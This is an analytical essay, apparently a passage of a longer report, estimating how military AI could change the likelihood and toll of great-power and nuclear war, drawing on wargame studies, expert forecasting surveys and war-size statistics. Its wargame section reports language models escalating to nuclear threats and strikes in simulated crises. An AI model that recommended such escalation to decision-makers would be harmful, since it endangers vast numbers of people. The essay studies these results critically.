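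Fast strikes could also lead to nuclear use by bringing one side close to defeat too quickly. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary by Leo Keay for the British defence institute RUSI, reports simulations of a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war involving Russia in 2035. Keay gave language models military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then ran the scenarios hundreds of times. The first nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose the regional war, well before its state was in danger of collapse. If AI helped one side win in days rather than months, the other would reach that point sooner and have less time to negotiate.

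Keay found the same pattern in tabletop exercises with people. This gives the simulation results less support than an independent test would, because he built lessons from such exercises into the simulations.

Weapons can also shorten the time for a decision. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response, but manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to less than ten. The commentary attributes part of the change to AI in the weapons' guidance. However, a submarine close to an enemy's coast could already deliver a missile in around ten minutes during the Cold War, so AI would be spreading an old danger to more weapons. A state that is confident it could retaliate after being hit still need not decide before the warheads land.

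### Cyberattacks on command systems

An intruder in an NC3 network could cut communications, insert false warnings or watch. AI could make each of these easier by finding flaws in software faster than defenders repair them. The attacker would still have to reach systems that states keep apart from public networks, get past checks on who sent each message, and defeat backup channels that use different equipment. Disconnecting the command system, as Fearon suggests, would remove many of the easier routes, but an attacker could still bribe a technician or exploit a component with hidden flaws.

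An intrusion could be dangerous even if it did no damage. Suppose that three days into a naval war, Chinese technicians find what looks like American code in a network that carries nuclear launch orders. The Americans may have put it there years earlier to gather intelligence, but the technicians cannot tell this from preparation for an attack, and their leaders may decide to send launch orders while they still can. If a third country planted the code and disguised its origin, the war could become nuclear because of a state that was not fighting in it.

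Maas and colleagues describe Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built as a safeguard against losing its leadership and could switch on in a crisis. If the system's sensors found signs of a nuclear attack and it had lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal almost automatically, with a few human operators still involved. If a cyberattack cut communications and the sensors gave a false reading, both conditions would be met without a nuclear attack, and the operators would be the only remaining protection.

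### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

States hide part of their nuclear forces so that an enemy cannot destroy them all. If AI could pick out a submarine's faint trace in ocean data, or follow missile trucks by satellite, a first strike might look possible. The attacker would need to find nearly every weapon, hit them before any could fire, and stop any survivors from receiving orders.

Having many weapons protects the defender, because a disarming strike has to destroy all of them. If an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of eight submarines at sea, and the attempts are independent, its chance of sinking all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the defender also has 100 mobile launchers on land, each with a 95% chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying every launcher is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, and on average five would survive. Decoys and movement lower the attacker's chances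 further. These calculations don't hold if one breakthrough exposes all the weapons at once, for example if AI could locate every launcher from the defender's own radio traffic.

Such a strike would be pre-emptive, made because leaders think nuclear war is imminent. It differs from the preventive war that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists among the dangers of an AI race. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that the enemy can see its launchers may plan to fire on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both measures protect its ability to retaliate but leave less protection against a false alarm like Petrov's.

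### Language models in simulated crises

The best-known experiments on AI and nuclear escalation tested language models. They offer indirect evidence about AI advice to leaders, but not about the software that reads radar tracks or follows submarines. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries and found that most escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. That year Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario altered their choices.

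In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play a nuclear crisis as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Each model played against the others and against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice for that turn before making its own. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

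The study became famous for its 95% figure, which matches two different counts in the paper, each 20 of the 21 games.

- In 20 games, both sides at least signalled nuclear action. The lowest such step, scored 125, is an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration".
- In 20 games, at least one side reached a score of 450 or more. The action at 450 is a nuclear strike on a military target, and Payne calls this range tactical use.

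King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the first count in its headline and quotes Payne on the second. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported the second as at least one nuclear detonation in 20 games. That may be slightly too many, because the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, and Payne records three occasions when a side threatened strategic attack but no one had crossed the threshold of use. The number of games with a real nuclear strike could be as low as 17. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put the figure at about 75%, without explaining the difference. The exception in the second count was the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond signalling.

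At most 11% of the models' moves were at 450 or above, so neither count supports AI Frontiers' claim that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The 329 turns contained 658 moves, about 31 per game. Payne lists 28 moves at 450 or above that were followed by another turn, and the total would be 70 even if both sides' last moves in all 21 games were also that high. A low rate per move can still lead to a nuclear strike in most games. If each move independently had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, 80% of games of average length would contain at least one.

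All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulated games. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both sides were told that the enemy was about to attack. Live Science wrongly says that no model chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents. On nuclear-level moves, the rule had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing the chosen action with one up to three steps higher, and only the affected side knew that the change was unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

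Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won 75% of its games when there was one. None of the three models used any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The most conciliatory action any of them chose was to return to its pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of moves.

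In the simulations, nuclear threats seldom made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in Payne's paper that figure covers every nuclear-level move from signalling upward. For moves at 450 or above, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

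A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), found much less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from fixed options in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. The 76 scenarios about escalation had five options: no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied which nuclear-armed state the model was advising, added sentences about threats to national survival to some versions, and asked every question five times with the options in random order. This produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

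The share of escalation answers that involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never chose it. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The added sentences raised the nuclear share by at most about 8 percentage points.

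The answers also varied between runs. They were the same in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of the questions the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce the same kind of answer.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap in their results. Part of the gap arises because one study counted games and the other counted single answers. If each decision carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games with 31 independent decisions would include at least one use. The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest.

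### Why simulated launches are weak evidence

In Payne's game, the side that chooses the more violent action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side wins by gaining enough territory. Nuclear combat reduces both sides' forces, but the game doesn't penalize civilian deaths, and it ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn. The rules also discount threats against cities until someone has used a nuclear weapon. A player who wants to win therefore has good reason to escalate, and a human player might escalate too.

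The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the models read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction", and in another that they must consider all options if the alternative was national annihilation. The models that held back in the open-ended games were in effect playing badly. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings firmly and that newer models may behave differently.

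The benchmark avoids the scoring problem, because models win nothing by choosing one option over another, but Jensen and colleagues left out private messages, consultation with allies and requests for more information. They also have no human answers to compare with the models', so the study can't show whether 8% or 23% is more than a panel of generals would choose.

The biggest limitation of both experiments is that neither measured how AI advice changes people's decisions, which is the main way a language model would affect the probability of nuclear war. To measure that, researchers would have to give AI advice to some officials in a simulated crisis but not to others, and compare their choices. Without that comparison, neither study gives a probability of war that could be used to estimate deaths. They do show that a model can readily recommend nuclear threats, that a deadline can undo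 its apparent restraint, and that it can answer the same question differently when asked again.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

Governments have little interest in letting a machine decide on nuclear war. AI Frontiers argues that elected leaders would face public outrage if they proposed it, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to order a launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions.

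There is also no obvious military need for AI in nuclear targeting. AI helps to find and hit thousands of moving targets in a long campaign, but most nuclear targets are large and fixed, and planners choose them in advance. An opponent would also have a strong incentive to feed false data to an automated system, and developers do not know how to make AI reliably resist such deception.

Formal commitments support this reluctance. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop. By August 2026, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea had made some statement of this kind, according to Jensen and colleagues. The Trump-Xi understanding of November 2026 would extend the principle to at least some other military decisions.

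These commitments make a fully automated launch unlikely, and any estimate should treat a war that begins with a machine giving the order as very unlikely. However, they required little sacrifice, because no leader seems to have wanted such a machine, and outsiders would have trouble verifying them. They also leave open most of the routes described above. A president who orders a launch because fused sensor data falsely show an attack has still kept a human in the loop. Petrov was also a human in the loop, and he helped that night because he had grounds to doubt the machine and was willing to report his doubt.

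The main evidence that leaders might delegate nuclear launch decisions to machines is Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Soviet leaders accepted this largely automatic system because they feared that an American strike would kill them before they could respond. AI could revive that fear if it made hidden missiles visible or command networks easier to break. Some American commentators have already called for an AI-supported version of Dead Hand, although Maas and colleagues report that senior defence officials rejected the idea and that few states show serious interest.

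AI could also make a nuclear crisis safer. Better warning software could filter out more reflections and radar ghosts. If it cut an analysis from six minutes to one, leaders with a 15-minute window would gain five minutes to think or make a telephone call. AI could also find flaws in NC3 software before an enemy did. Keay suggests in his RUSI commentary that analysts could use models to explore far more paths through a crisis than human wargames can, and so learn where escalation tends to get out of control. These benefits are as plausible as the dangers, but they depend on the choices governments make, since the five minutes saved would not help if commanders used them to launch earlier.

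### Likelier use and larger exchanges

A military use of AI can change both the chance that a crisis goes nuclear and the number of weapons states then fire, sometimes raising one while lowering the other. The table gives only the likely direction of each effect because nobody has measured its size.

| Use of AI | Chance of first nuclear use | Size of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Warning software that misreads data | Higher | Probably large, because the state believes it faces a major attack |
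| Warning software that catches errors | Lower | Little direct effect |
| Faster conventional strikes | Higher if one side faces sudden defeat | Possibly limited at first |
| Cyberattack on NC3 | Higher | Larger if leaders cannot order a halt |
| Tracking of hidden missiles | Higher | Smaller if a first strike destroys them, larger if the owner fires them early |

An estimate needs both the chance that a conventional war goes nuclear and the chance that a nuclear war grows into a large exchange. Suppose the first is 10% and the second is 20%, so the chance of a large exchange is 2%. If AI doubles the first to 20% but better communications halve the second to 10%, the chance of a large exchange is still 2%, while the chance of a limited nuclear war rises from 8% to 18%. Counting only the wars that go nuclear would make it appear that AI had doubled the danger, even though the deadliest kind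 of war had become no more likely.

In Keay's simulations, nuclear use usually stayed limited and aimed at military targets, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage. Payne's games also had far more tactical strikes than all-out wars. Neither is a sound basis for estimating real probabilities, but they suggest that the first use of a nuclear weapon and a full nuclear exchange need separate estimates.

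Tracking hidden missiles most clearly shows how AI could reduce deaths from retaliation but make a first strike more likely. Suppose a state has 100 mobile missiles, and AI raises the share that an enemy could destroy in a first strike from 50% to 90%. The state could then retaliate with only 10 missiles instead of 50, which would save many lives in the attacking country. But an enemy that expects 10 missiles in return is more likely to strike than one that expects 50, and the strike itself would kill people around the bases and roads where the missiles were. The state that owns the missiles also has a reason to fire all 100 at the first sign of an attack.

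Over a longer period, the state could build more missiles. To have 50 left after an attack by an enemy that can destroy nine-tenths of the force, it would need 500. Those missiles would still exist if the tracking technology turned out not to work, and the state could fire them in a later war that had nothing to do with AI.

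## How likely such a war is, and what forecasters say about AI

States have used nuclear weapons in only one war, against an enemy that had none, so researchers cannot calculate the probability of nuclear war between great powers from past cases. They ask people for their judgement instead. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They recruited 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

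### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

The main question was how likely a nuclear catastrophe was by 2045, with catastrophe defined as more than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons within five years. The participants gave their estimates in spring 2024, and 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

| Group | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
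| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' forecasts were spread more widely than the gap between the two medians. A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

A nuclear war that destroyed three naval bases and killed 200,000 people would not count toward the 5% forecast, which requires 10 million deaths. Some participants with low forecasts argued that a toll that high would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they thought unlikely. The 5% already includes both the chance that a nuclear war happens and the chance that it is that deadly. Multiplying it by the chance that a nuclear war grows large would count that second chance twice.

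Most of the experts' 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 also comes from conflicts other than great-power war. The researchers asked which pair of adversaries would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Experts who had not chosen a given pair as their specialty gave median answers of 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for the United States and China. The 12 experts who had chosen the United States and China put that pair at 15%. Russia and NATO or the United States and China would therefore be the main cause in roughly a third of cases, which puts the chance of a great-power nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at a little under 2%. For the United States and China alone, it is between 0.5% and 0.75%. These are rough products of medians, and a war in Korea could draw in China, but attributing the whole 5% to great-power rivalry would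 overstate that risk about threefold.

### Fighting before 2030

Williams and colleagues also asked about possible events before 2030, including military conflict that kills more than 500 people in a calendar year. Fighting on that scale between American and Chinese or Russian forces would be a great-power war, though perhaps a small one. Participants estimated the probability of each event and how their forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would change if they knew the event would happen. The table shows the median answers, experts' first and superforecasters' second.

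| Event before 2030 | Probability | Forecast of catastrophe multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% / 19% | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| Over 500 deaths, United States and China | 10% / 6% | 1.8 / 2 |
| Over 500 deaths, United States and Russia | 5% / 1.8% | 3.1 / 2.8 |
| Over 500 deaths, Russia and another NATO state | 10% / 5.5% | 3 / 1.9 |

Adding the two American rows gives a chance of great-power war of about 15% according to the experts and 8% according to the superforecasters over a little under six years, or about 2.8% and 1.4% a year. Stephen Clare's 80,000 Hours profile gives a one-in-three chance before 2050, which implies roughly 1.5% a year. If that rate held until 2100, the chance of at least one such war would be about two in three. The superforecasters and Clare therefore agree fairly well on how often great powers will fight, although both had little evidence beyond the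 same history.

The experts' 25% estimate for Taiwan is now out of date, because almost half of the period it covers had passed without an invasion by late 2026. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of an invasion between then and 2030 would be about 15%. But the risk may vary, because China's forces are growing and its leaders may have a date in mind.

The last column roughly shows how often a conventional war between great powers would end in nuclear catastrophe. If American and Chinese forces fought, the experts' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 would rise from 5% to about 9%, and the superforecasters' from 1% to about 2%. By these estimates, more than nine in ten such wars would not lead to one. Many might still involve nuclear weapons, since a few strikes on ships or airfields would probably kill far fewer than 10 million people.

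### Why the Taiwan figure is not an effect

The 2.3 measures how much people's forecasts of nuclear catastrophe would change if they learned that Taiwan would be invaded. Williams and colleagues warn against reading it as the amount by which the invasion itself would raise the risk, because such news also carries information about the rest of the world. For example, someone who learns that the United States and Russia will sign an arms treaty may lower their forecast because the treaty shows that relations have improved, even if they think the treaty itself won't reduce the risk.

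An invented example shows how large this difference can be. Suppose half of all possible futures are tense and half are calm. In tense futures China invades with a probability of 45%, and the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 9% whether it invades or not. In calm futures the two numbers are 5% and 1%. Overall, the chance of an invasion is 25% and the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, as in the experts' median answers. Nine in ten invasions happen in tense futures, so a forecaster who learns of an invasion should expect a catastrophe with a probability of

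0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 1% = 8.2%

That is 1.6 times the original 5%, even though the invasion in this example causes no catastrophes.

The survey can also understate the effect of an invasion that America resisted. Beijing would be more likely to invade if it expected the United States to stay out, and an invasion without American involvement is less likely to go nuclear.

The experts' answers show signs of the problem. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% overall and 11.5% with an invasion, it must be about 2.8% without one to average 5%. An invasion then goes with a fourfold higher probability of catastrophe than no invasion, which is what epidemiologists usually mean by relative risk. More than half of the nuclear catastrophes would also occur in futures where China invades Taiwan before 2030. Yet the experts expected the United States and China to be the main cause in only 10% to 15% of cases.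 Some of this conflict arises from combining the medians of different people, because the ratio of 2.3 between 11.5% and 5% is based on only 36 experts, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1 (no change) to 5.5. But the conflict would also be expected if an invasion were partly a symptom of a more dangerous world.

In a later round on policies, such as limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems, the researchers told participants to count only causal effects. They did not give that instruction for Taiwan, so the 2.3 figure is not a direct estimate of the effect of an AI-related crisis there.

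One of the main fears about military AI is that it could make missile submarines easier to detect, but the median participant would not change their forecast if this happened. Perhaps most participants trusted the rest of the nuclear forces or expected countermeasures. Faulty warning software would make it more likely that a state fires a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believes it is under attack, the kind of error that Petrov helped to avoid. The experts' median estimate of the chance of this happening before 2030 was 1.3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.1%.

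### How far forecasts of nuclear war agree

Williams and colleagues compare their results with earlier surveys, including the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 12 experts and 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The experts' median estimate was 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 1.8% by 2050 and 4% by 2100.

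The superforecasters' estimates from the two surveys are hard to reconcile. At the yearly rate implied by the tournament, the chance of 800 million deaths over the 21 years to 2045 is about 1.3%. In 2024 a partly or wholly different group of superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of at least 10 million deaths, which should be more likely because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. No individual forecaster was necessarily inconsistent, but the choice of group and year evidently mattered as much as an eightyfold change in the death toll, so small differences between such medians mean little.

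Forecasts of a specific crisis vary even more. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe three workshops that they held in 2024 on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China. Each brought together 12 to 14 people, among them nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. They read four imaginary crises set in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would pass from each of these steps to the next:

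- 100 more deaths
- an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces
- nuclear use by the adversary in the region
- American nuclear use
- a nuclear attack on an American state

For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last step, the attack, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. One participant's answers implied a chance of about 9%, and another's implied about one in a billion trillion.

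Part of this spread comes from multiplying small probabilities. A participant who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance of leading to the next gets a final probability of one in 100,000. Another who gives each step 1% gets one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The same can happen to any estimate that multiplies a chain of guesses, including the one by Kempkey and colleagues for small wars that draw in great powers.

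The participants agreed more about how a nuclear war would end. In about two-thirds of cases, their answers implied that a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's use in the region, less likely after American use, and least likely after an attack on an American state. This is only weak reassurance, because Kwong and colleagues counted any nuclear explosion outside the adversary's own territory as use, including a test over the sea, and participants thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a conflict to become nuclear. The chance that a war would stop after a demonstration is little guide to whether it would stop after the destruction of an American base.

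The answers also implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, fewer than 100 people would have died by then. Warning systems could therefore be operating in a crisis, with leaders inclined to expect an attack, before much fighting had taken place.

### What surveys about AI count

None of these forecasts separates wars that AI would cause from other wars. Three recent surveys included direct questions about AI, each with a different threshold for what counts as a disaster.

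*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom have worked for the American government. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey between April and July 2026. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters about disasters, and published the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025, and let them revise their answers after seeing the others' answers.

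| Survey | What counts as a disaster | Would a war that AI helped to cause count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | AI causes more than 10 million deaths before 2050 | Unclear |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related deaths of more than 10% of people within five years | Unclear, and only if the war was enormous |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to rights or democracy, by 2030 | Yes if AI weapons did the harm; a war over AI has no clear category |

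Among the security practitioners, 54% expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China. This is the survey result most relevant to AI and great-power war, but it doesn't show how large an increase they expected. The 54% would include both someone who thinks AI raises the risk of war from 10% to 10.1% and someone who thinks AI triples it.

The practitioners gave numerical but less specific answers about catastrophe. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, reports as its headline figure that 40% saw at least a 5% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. The full report adds that 26% put the chance at 10% or more. Since only 40% chose 5% or higher, the median answer was below 5%, and the most common answers were between 1% and 5%. The release also reports that 61% placed the risk at or above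 the level they would accept, but only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a number for both questions, so that share represents about 34 people.

A respondent could reasonably count a nuclear war set off by faulty warning software as AI-caused. It is harder to say whether a Chinese attack on American data centres would count, because people would have caused that war to stop an AI system from being finished. Both surveys use a threshold of 10 million deaths, but adding these answers to the nuclear experts' 5% would count a nuclear war caused by an AI error twice.

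The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the risk under two assumptions about technical progress by 2030. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe was:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
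| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The threshold of 10% of humanity rules out most wars. A conventional war that killed 20 million people would fall far short, and so would a nuclear war that killed 300 million. Only a nuclear war on the largest scale, probably with a famine, could meet it.

Panel members also seem to have understood "AI-related" differently. The institute's summary describes the catastrophe in one place as "directly caused by AI" and elsewhere as AI-related, a looser phrase that might cover a war over Taiwan in which software chose the targets. Some forecasters wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Almost any future great-power war would count as AI-related on the first view but only a few would on the second, so part of the forecasters' disagreement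 about numbers is about definitions. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

The fivefold difference between slow and rapid progress by 2050 has the same weakness as the Taiwan figure. If AI advances very quickly, governments may also be spending heavily and trusting each other less. Slowing the technology would not necessarily remove those dangers.

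The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts gave it a 62% chance by 2050. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The forecast covers accidents as well as fighting, so a single airliner crash caused by AI could meet the threshold.

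Saeri and colleagues found the highest probabilities over the shortest period. If governments and companies took no new measures, the experts estimated a 21% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and a 16.6% chance from competition to develop AI. With practical, affordable safety measures, the estimates fell to 12% and 7%.

Neither number can be used to estimate war deaths. A cyberattack that cost banks $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, and the published results do not separate that outcome from one with a million deaths. The competition category describes companies or states racing ahead and releasing unsafe systems, but does not mention governments attacking each other to stop the race, the danger Burdette and Demelash studied. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which explains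 the result to the public, lists "more than one million deaths" first, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that for the forecast.

### Who answered, and how good their record is

Superforecasters have the best record of any of these groups. In tournaments run for American intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015, they predicted political events better than their competitors. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for such skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months. That evidence shows that superforecasters think carefully about probabilities, but it doesn't show that they can predict events 20 years ahead. Forecasters with excellent records can also disagree widely. Kwong and colleagues report that when eight of them estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month, their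 answers covered seven orders of magnitude.

Nuclear experts know more about the weapons and the governments that own them, but they may have entered the field because they were already worried. Williams and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking people to nominate both colleagues who agreed with them and colleagues who disagreed. They had very few participants from East Asia, which is a serious gap for any question about Taiwan. Expertise may not make people more pessimistic. In the Carnegie workshops, it was unrelated to the estimated risk of escalation.

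The security practitioners were recruited through professional networks and recommendations. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the survey, and those already concerned about AI were probably more likely to accept. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker from the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many respondents are serving officials. Such officials could advise a president in a crisis, so their belief that AI makes escalation with China more likely could affect events whether or not it is correct.

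The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed study AI risk and have no tested record of forecasting. Some put themselves forward, and all rated only the risks they said they knew about, so those who rated weapons had chosen to work on weapons. The survey reports means, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the other surveys mostly report medians. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

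Waiting to see what happens will settle few of these differences. In a 2005 survey, 79 security experts gave a median 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and none happened. But someone who had started out thinking that a true chance of 20% and one of 2% were equally likely should still have given the 20% figure a 45% probability after those ten years. Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom Kwong and colleagues cite, American intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops at Kherson. Russia withdrew the troops before that could happen, so the estimate was never tested.

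### The median may be the wrong number

Expected deaths should be calculated from the mean of equally credible forecasts, rather than the median. Suppose three such forecasts put the chance of a war that would kill 100 million people at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their mean is 12%, which gives 12 million expected deaths, while the median of 5% gives 5 million. The median is still a sensible summary of opinion, because one extreme answer has little effect on it.

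The published quartiles set a minimum for the nuclear experts' mean. A quarter of them answered at least 18.5%, another quarter at least 5%, and another at least 1%:

0.25 × 18.5% + 0.25 × 5% + 0.25 × 1% ≈ 6.1%

The true mean is probably well above that, since many answers in the top quarter must have been much higher than 18.5%. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives a minimum mean of about 0.9%.

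The mean depends heavily on the highest forecasts, which may come from the best informed people or the least careful. A cautious calculation would therefore try several values for the probability of nuclear catastrophe by 2045, with 1% as the low value, 5% as the middle and perhaps 10% as the high, and attribute roughly a third of each to wars between great powers. The surveys about AI are not a reason to raise any of these values, because the nuclear forecasters were already estimating the risk in a world with AI.

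## Deaths in the fighting, conventional and nuclear

Most great-power wars would probably not end in a nuclear catastrophe, so an estimate of direct deaths starts with conventional war.

### The sizes of past wars

The First World War killed between 14.7 and 18.4 million people and the Second between 48 and 85 million, according to historical sources compiled in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015). The ranges are wide partly because historians disagree about which deaths from hunger and disease to include.

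Almost no war comes near these figures. The Correlates of War dataset, the usual source for such statistics, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives their median size as 7,900 battle deaths, which excludes civilians. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths, about 2,100 times the median. Its full toll was about 66 million, four times its battle deaths.

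A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme cases are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. In the mid-twentieth century the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that war sizes follow a power law, in which the chance of a war falls by a fixed factor each time its size increases tenfold. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this with modern methods. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, found that a power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. His result gives the chance that a new war between states will kill at least *x* soldiers:

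**P = 0.54 × (x / 7,061)^−0.53**

The 0.54 is the share of wars above the minimum, 51 out of 95, and the 0.53 is Clauset's exponent of 1.53 minus 1. For a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, *x* is about 2,356 times the minimum:

0.54 × 2,356^−0.53 ≈ 0.9%

A new war between states has begun every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 per century. The chance that at least one of the 52 is that large is about 37%. Clauset's figure is 43% because he averages over many curves fitted to resampled data instead of using only the best-fitting one. The other rows of this table are calculated with the same formula.

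| Battle deaths of at least | Share of wars | Chance of one or more in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9% | 87% |
| 16.6 million | 0.9% | 37% |
| 100 million | 0.3% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 5% |

A war ten times as large is only about 3.4 times as rare, so wars with 10 to 100 million battle deaths add about three times as much to the expected toll as wars with 1 to 10 million. An estimate based on a typical war would therefore miss most of the expected deaths.

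### Where the curve ends

If the power law had no upper limit, the average death toll would be infinite. A war cannot kill more people than exist, so the curve must stop somewhere, and the average depends on where. The following averages assume that wars follow the power law up to a ceiling and that any war that would have exceeded the ceiling ends there. If the ceiling is the battle deaths of the Second World War, the average war above 7,061 deaths kills about 570,000 soldiers. If it is the world's population of 8 billion, the average is about 10.5 million.

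Cirillo and Taleb handle the ceiling by stretching the scale. They replace each toll *Y* with

**φ(Y) = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))**

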